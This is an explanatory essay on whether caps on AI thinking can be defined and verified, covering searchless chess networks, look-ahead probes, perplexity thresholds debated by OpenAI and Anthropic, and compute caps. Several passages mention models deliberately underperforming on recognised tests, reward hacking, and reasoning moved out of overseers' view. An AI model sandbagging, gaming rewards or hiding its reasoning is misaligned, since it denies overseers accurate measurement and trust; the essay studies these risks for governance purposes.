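More reasoning raised Opus's score by 8 points when reasoning took no time and lowered it by 14 when it did, an interaction of −22 points. Chance could explain some of this, since each figure comes from only 50 tasks. The pattern also varied between models. Kimi-K3 improved from 24% to 36% with more reasoning even when tokens took time. In another set of real-time contests, *Beyond Scaling* (2026) found that a version of the model Qwen3 without extended reasoning finished nearly 200 rating points above the version with it.

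Tang and colleagues gave every model the same labelled screenshots and the same set of actions, so they didn't vary perception or control. Reasoning effort isn't a precise way to control delay. Yu found that GPT-6.1 Sol responded slightly faster at high effort than at medium. In a running game, these models also can't both reason at length and react quickly. Researchers can combine the two only by pausing the game, which changes it for any human opponent as well.

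## Whether a limit on thinking can be defined and checked

A referee can count an agent's clicks and time its reactions from outside, but can't observe its thinking. Tang and colleagues used "low" and "high" reasoning settings, but each developer chose those labels, and nobody else can tell from them how much thinking the model does.

To cap thinking, a designer needs a measurable quantity that limits how good the agent's decisions can get. If a developer can improve the decisions without increasing that quantity, the cap will soon become ineffective. If the aim is parity with a person, the designer also needs to know the quantity's value in humans.

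### Strong chess without search

A node budget caps the number of positions a program examines, so it restricts only programs that search. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to play chess without searching. It never works out what the board would look like after a move.

The team took ten million games from the website Lichess. For each position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. The network learned to reproduce these estimates from about 15 billion examples. In a game, it scores each legal move once and plays the highest-scoring one. The largest version has 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people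 on Lichess.

Against other programs, however, the same network reached a rating of only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people resign lost games while programs play on, and the network was poor at finishing games it was winning. It received only the current position, so it couldn't detect repetition. When several moves looked certain to win, it could switch between them without making progress, so the researchers let Stockfish choose in those cases. Fast games also give people little time to calculate.

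The network depended on search all the same, because Stockfish had done the searching beforehand. Fifteen billion estimates at 50 milliseconds each come to

$$1.5 \times 10^{10} \times 0.05 \text{ s} = 7.5 \times 10^{8} \text{ s},$$

or about 24 years on a single processor. The network's moves weren't cheap either. A transformer performs roughly two operations per parameter for each symbol it reads, and this one reads about 80 symbols for each move it scores. With 35 legal moves, a decision takes about

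$$2 \times (2.7 \times 10^8) \times 80 \times 35 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{12} \text{ operations}.$$

A cap of one position per move would allow all of this.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a searchless network that matched the earlier one with about a thirtieth of the computation, largely because it better represented how squares relate to each other. It could also recognise a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. Engines that search often misjudge fortresses because they can look many moves ahead without reaching anything that settles the game.

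### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that runs no search might still calculate future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, with its search switched off. The network keeps separate internal values for each square of the board, so researchers can change the values for one square at a time.

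The researchers chose puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position with a different best move, ran the network on both positions, and copied the values for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network doesn't use a square's values to choose its move, copying them should make little difference. Copying the values for the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply reduced the network's preference for the right move far more than copying the values for most other squares.

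The team also trained a probe, a simple program that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal values. The probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. It was too simple to work out much chess on its own, so the network had probably done most of the calculation. The results apply to puzzles the researchers selected because they seemed to require look-ahead, and the network may look ahead much less in ordinary positions.

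Diogo Cruz extended the work in 2025 and found that the same network used information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and that it processed alternative lines as well as the main one. The depth of its lookahead varied greatly between positions.

Bush, Chung and colleagues found something closer to a complete plan in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The agent had learned by trial and error, without being given a search procedure or a model of the game. Its network runs several rounds of internal calculation before each move.

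The researchers trained probes to predict whether, and in which direction, the agent would later push a box off each square. These predictions formed a map of the agent's intended route, and the map became more accurate as the agent had more rounds to think. They then wrote a different route into the network's internal values, and the agent often followed it. This is stronger evidence than the probes alone, because a network could contain information about the future without using it.

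Taufeeque and colleagues had noticed in 2024 that a similar Sokoban agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. When they made it wait a few steps first while its network kept calculating, most of the circling disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to gain time to think. A limit on computation per move would not have prevented this, because the agent could spread its planning over several moves.

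Language models do something similar when they write verse. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku selected candidate rhymes before it began the line that would end with one. When they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a line that ended with a different rhyme.

So far, researchers can use these methods to establish only a minimum for how far ahead a network plans, so they can't confirm that it stays within a cap. A successful probe shows that the network looks at least a certain distance ahead. If a probe finds nothing beyond that distance, the network might not look further, or it might store its plan in a form the probe can't read.

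The number of layers in a network sets a firm maximum on how many steps it can perform in a row, because each layer has to wait for the one before it. A network with 15 layers can perform at most 15 steps before it answers. But each layer can work on many possibilities at once, and a model that writes out its reasoning passes through all its layers again for every token. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, it can perform up to a million steps in a row.

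### Five things to measure

| Measure | What a cap on it limits | What it misses | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions examined | Explicit search | Look-ahead inside a network | Anyone who can inspect the program |
| Computation per decision | All the arithmetic done before an action | Work done in training or on earlier moves, and better algorithms | Whoever runs the computers, or an inspector with access to them |
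| Reasoning length | Intermediate steps written as text | Calculation within each token, and other copies working in parallel | The company that runs the model |
| Training computation | The size of a training run | Better methods, and long thinking after training | A regulator with records of chips and electricity use |
| Scores on tasks | Performance that testers have seen | Abilities nobody tested, and deliberate underperformance | Independent testers with access to the agent |

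Reasoning length looks like the easiest of these to check, since many companies already charge by the token. But a token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one, so the same limit allows the large model more computation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that models with stronger initial training can do more of their reasoning internally, without it appearing in the text. A tight limit on text would give developers a reason to train models to reason that way, which would leave overseers less to read.

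Of the five measures, only task scores have a natural human value, because people can take the same tests. They also apply to any kind of agent. However, a test becomes less useful as models improve. Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the exam's questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%, and a cap of 95% would have no effect.

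Longer tasks postpone the problem but are harder to score precisely. One common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Understanding AI reports that the estimate for one model ranged from 5 to 66 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for the testing organisation METR that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

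A low score can also come from a poor test. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software connecting it to the test, and a tester who had only the standard software would have scored it well below a cap of 90%. If a cap rewards low scores, the developer has no reason to help testers find the better setup, and an agent that recognises the test might deliberately underperform without being told to.

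### Better decisions from the same computation

The measures of computation share a different weakness, because training can make each operation more useful. In AlphaZero, for example, a network suggested promising moves, a search examined them, and training adjusted the network towards the moves that came out best in the search. The next search then started from better suggestions. After many rounds, the network could immediately pick a move that an earlier version had needed a long search to find.

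Andy Jones measured the exchange rate in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using the board game Hex. Ten times as much computation in training could replace about 15 times as much during play. To reduce the computation needed during play by a factor of $s$ without losing strength, a developer therefore has to multiply the training computation by about

$$10^{\log s / \log 15}$$

For $s = 1{,}000$ this is roughly 350. That is a lot of computation, but the developer does it only once, while a saving during play applies to every move of every game. Jones worked with small boards, and the rate is probably different for other tasks.

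Better methods can also reduce the computation needed for training itself. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate continued, a training run limited to $C$ operations would, after $t$ months, be as useful as an earlier run of

$$C \times 2^{t/8}$$

After four years, a fixed cap would be only as strict as one 64 times higher was at the start. To stay equally strict, the cap would have to halve every eight months, and regulators would have to know how quickly companies were improving methods they keep secret.

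A computation cap works much better for one finished agent. A designer can fix the network's parameters, test the agent against people at several budgets, and choose the budget that gives the level of play they want. Anyone can later confirm that the parameters haven't changed by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. Because training has stopped, the agent will keep playing at about the same strength on the same budget, provided it can't save notes or use new tools. This is enough for a chess opponent, but it doesn't help with a limit meant to apply to whatever a company builds next.

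### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a limit of that second kind. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, they would have to show that they could still monitor their models.

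They want to set the thresholds by perplexity, alongside other tests, and call it their closest approximation to a model's IQ. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model reads $N$ tokens and gives each token $x_i$ a probability based on those before it, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is $64^{1/4} \approx 2.8$. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm, called log-perplexity or loss, which here is 1.04.

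OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks a model gets its intelligence from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text, and that later training draws that intelligence out. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

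If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with the model that did the mathematics. That seems a small change for such a large difference in ability, and nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point. Pachocki treats this as a reason to watch perplexity. Testers can only test for abilities they have thought of, but an improvement in prediction is a sign that others may be coming.

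He also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. A model's loss is the sum of two parts,

$$L = H + D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $H$ is the unpredictability of the text itself and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the model's distance from the best possible predictions. Suppose a model improves from 0.80 to 0.70. If $H$ is 0.60, it has removed half of its remaining error, but if $H$ is 0.30, only a fifth. A threshold of 0.70 could therefore be close to perfection or a long way from it.

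A more awkward problem with using perplexity to measure how far AI exceeds people is that the human level is not a useful starting point. In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token of ordinary web text and found that people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI had passed people before it could reliably hold a conversation. A developer could still set thresholds by testing what models at each perplexity level can do, but those tests would then provide the comparison with people, and perplexity would only be a proxy for their results.

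Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Some models divide text into longer tokens than others, and a longer token is harder to predict. A loss of 0.8 on tokens that average four characters and a loss of 1.0 on tokens that average five both come to 0.2 per character. Converting to characters solves this, but companies also train and test on different text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared, not their heights. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that even the figures within OpenAI's curve may not allow for a change in how its models divide text.

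A shared threshold would need a common test text that no developer had seen, and someone trustworthy to run each company's model on it before any further training. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

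### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool and says he is eager to work on shared measures, but he sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The main one is that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. IT之家 reports that he compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI calculates the index by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

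| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

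Data from longer periods also support him. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Yet according to Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit would have caught very little of this unusually rapid progress.

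Kaplan also thinks that loss is easy to manipulate. A limit on it gives developers a reason to raise the measured loss, when they would usually be tempted to lower it. For example, a company could exclude any text resembling the test from pretraining and teach the model that material later.

His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Flawed rewards encourage reward hacking, so the cap might lead to models that were just as capable but less well behaved. This would be another substitution, this time between two ways of improving a model's thinking. As evidence that stronger pretraining may be safer, he cites Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, which are lower for Fable 5.2, its largest recent model (2.67), than for Haiku 5.5, its smallest (3.19). But he notes that more capable models are better at recognising tests,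 which makes those scores harder to trust.

Pachocki had already conceded that his measure, perplexity, neglects advances outside pretraining. He notes that writing out a chain of reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without changing its perplexity. He and the chief executive both propose using perplexity with other measurements, so the two companies disagree mainly about which measure should come first. Perplexity is better for abilities that no test yet covers, but Kaplan gives strong evidence that it would be a poor limit by itself.

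Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability scores taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. He would also place outside auditors inside companies and have companies wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Most of these measures either limit what a company may do with a model or test for a specific danger, and don't measure how much the model thinks.

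### Hard caps on computation

Other people would limit computation directly, because it runs on physical chips that inspectors can count. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes hard caps of $10^{27}$ operations for training a model and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running one. To enforce these caps, he suggests building security features into AI chips so that large groups of them work only with permission.

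The second cap covers thinking after training, which most legal thresholds ignore. But it is far above human parity, since it would allow a system to use about 100,000 H100 chips at once, or 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure of $10^{15}$ operations per second for the brain. Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence, not match a machine to a person, so a generous cap might serve his purpose if computation were a reliable guide to ability.

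Recent disclosures make that doubtful. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, revealed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. Aguirre's cap would permit training runs at least ten times as large. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects it to accelerate as AI does more of the research.

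California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, also begins to apply at a threshold of $10^{26}$. McCandlish warns that relying on that figure alone would miss some very capable models, and Anthropic has recommended $10^{25}$ since June. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) anticipated part of the problem in January 2025, pointing out that new laws mostly assumed larger pretraining runs would make AI more capable, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning after training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an example from later that year, GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates used less pretraining computation than its predecessor.

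Checking a computation cap is difficult but may be possible. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that AI chips could occasionally save a fingerprint of the parameters they were working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check the fingerprints against it, so a secret run would leave fingerprints that matched no record. Inspectors could learn how much computation went into a model without seeing the model, but the scheme depends on controlling nearly all the advanced chips and on nobody tampering with them.

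*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the total computation that companies use to improve AI, instead of the size of each run. This could also slow the improvement of algorithms, because researchers need computation to test new ideas. Deciding what counts is difficult because a company could relabel its capability research as safety work. Counting everything a company does would avoid this problem, but it would also restrict real safety research. Westover and Sheffield exempt some work and accept that their definition will wrongly count some harmless activities, which they consider much less serious than missing harmful ones.
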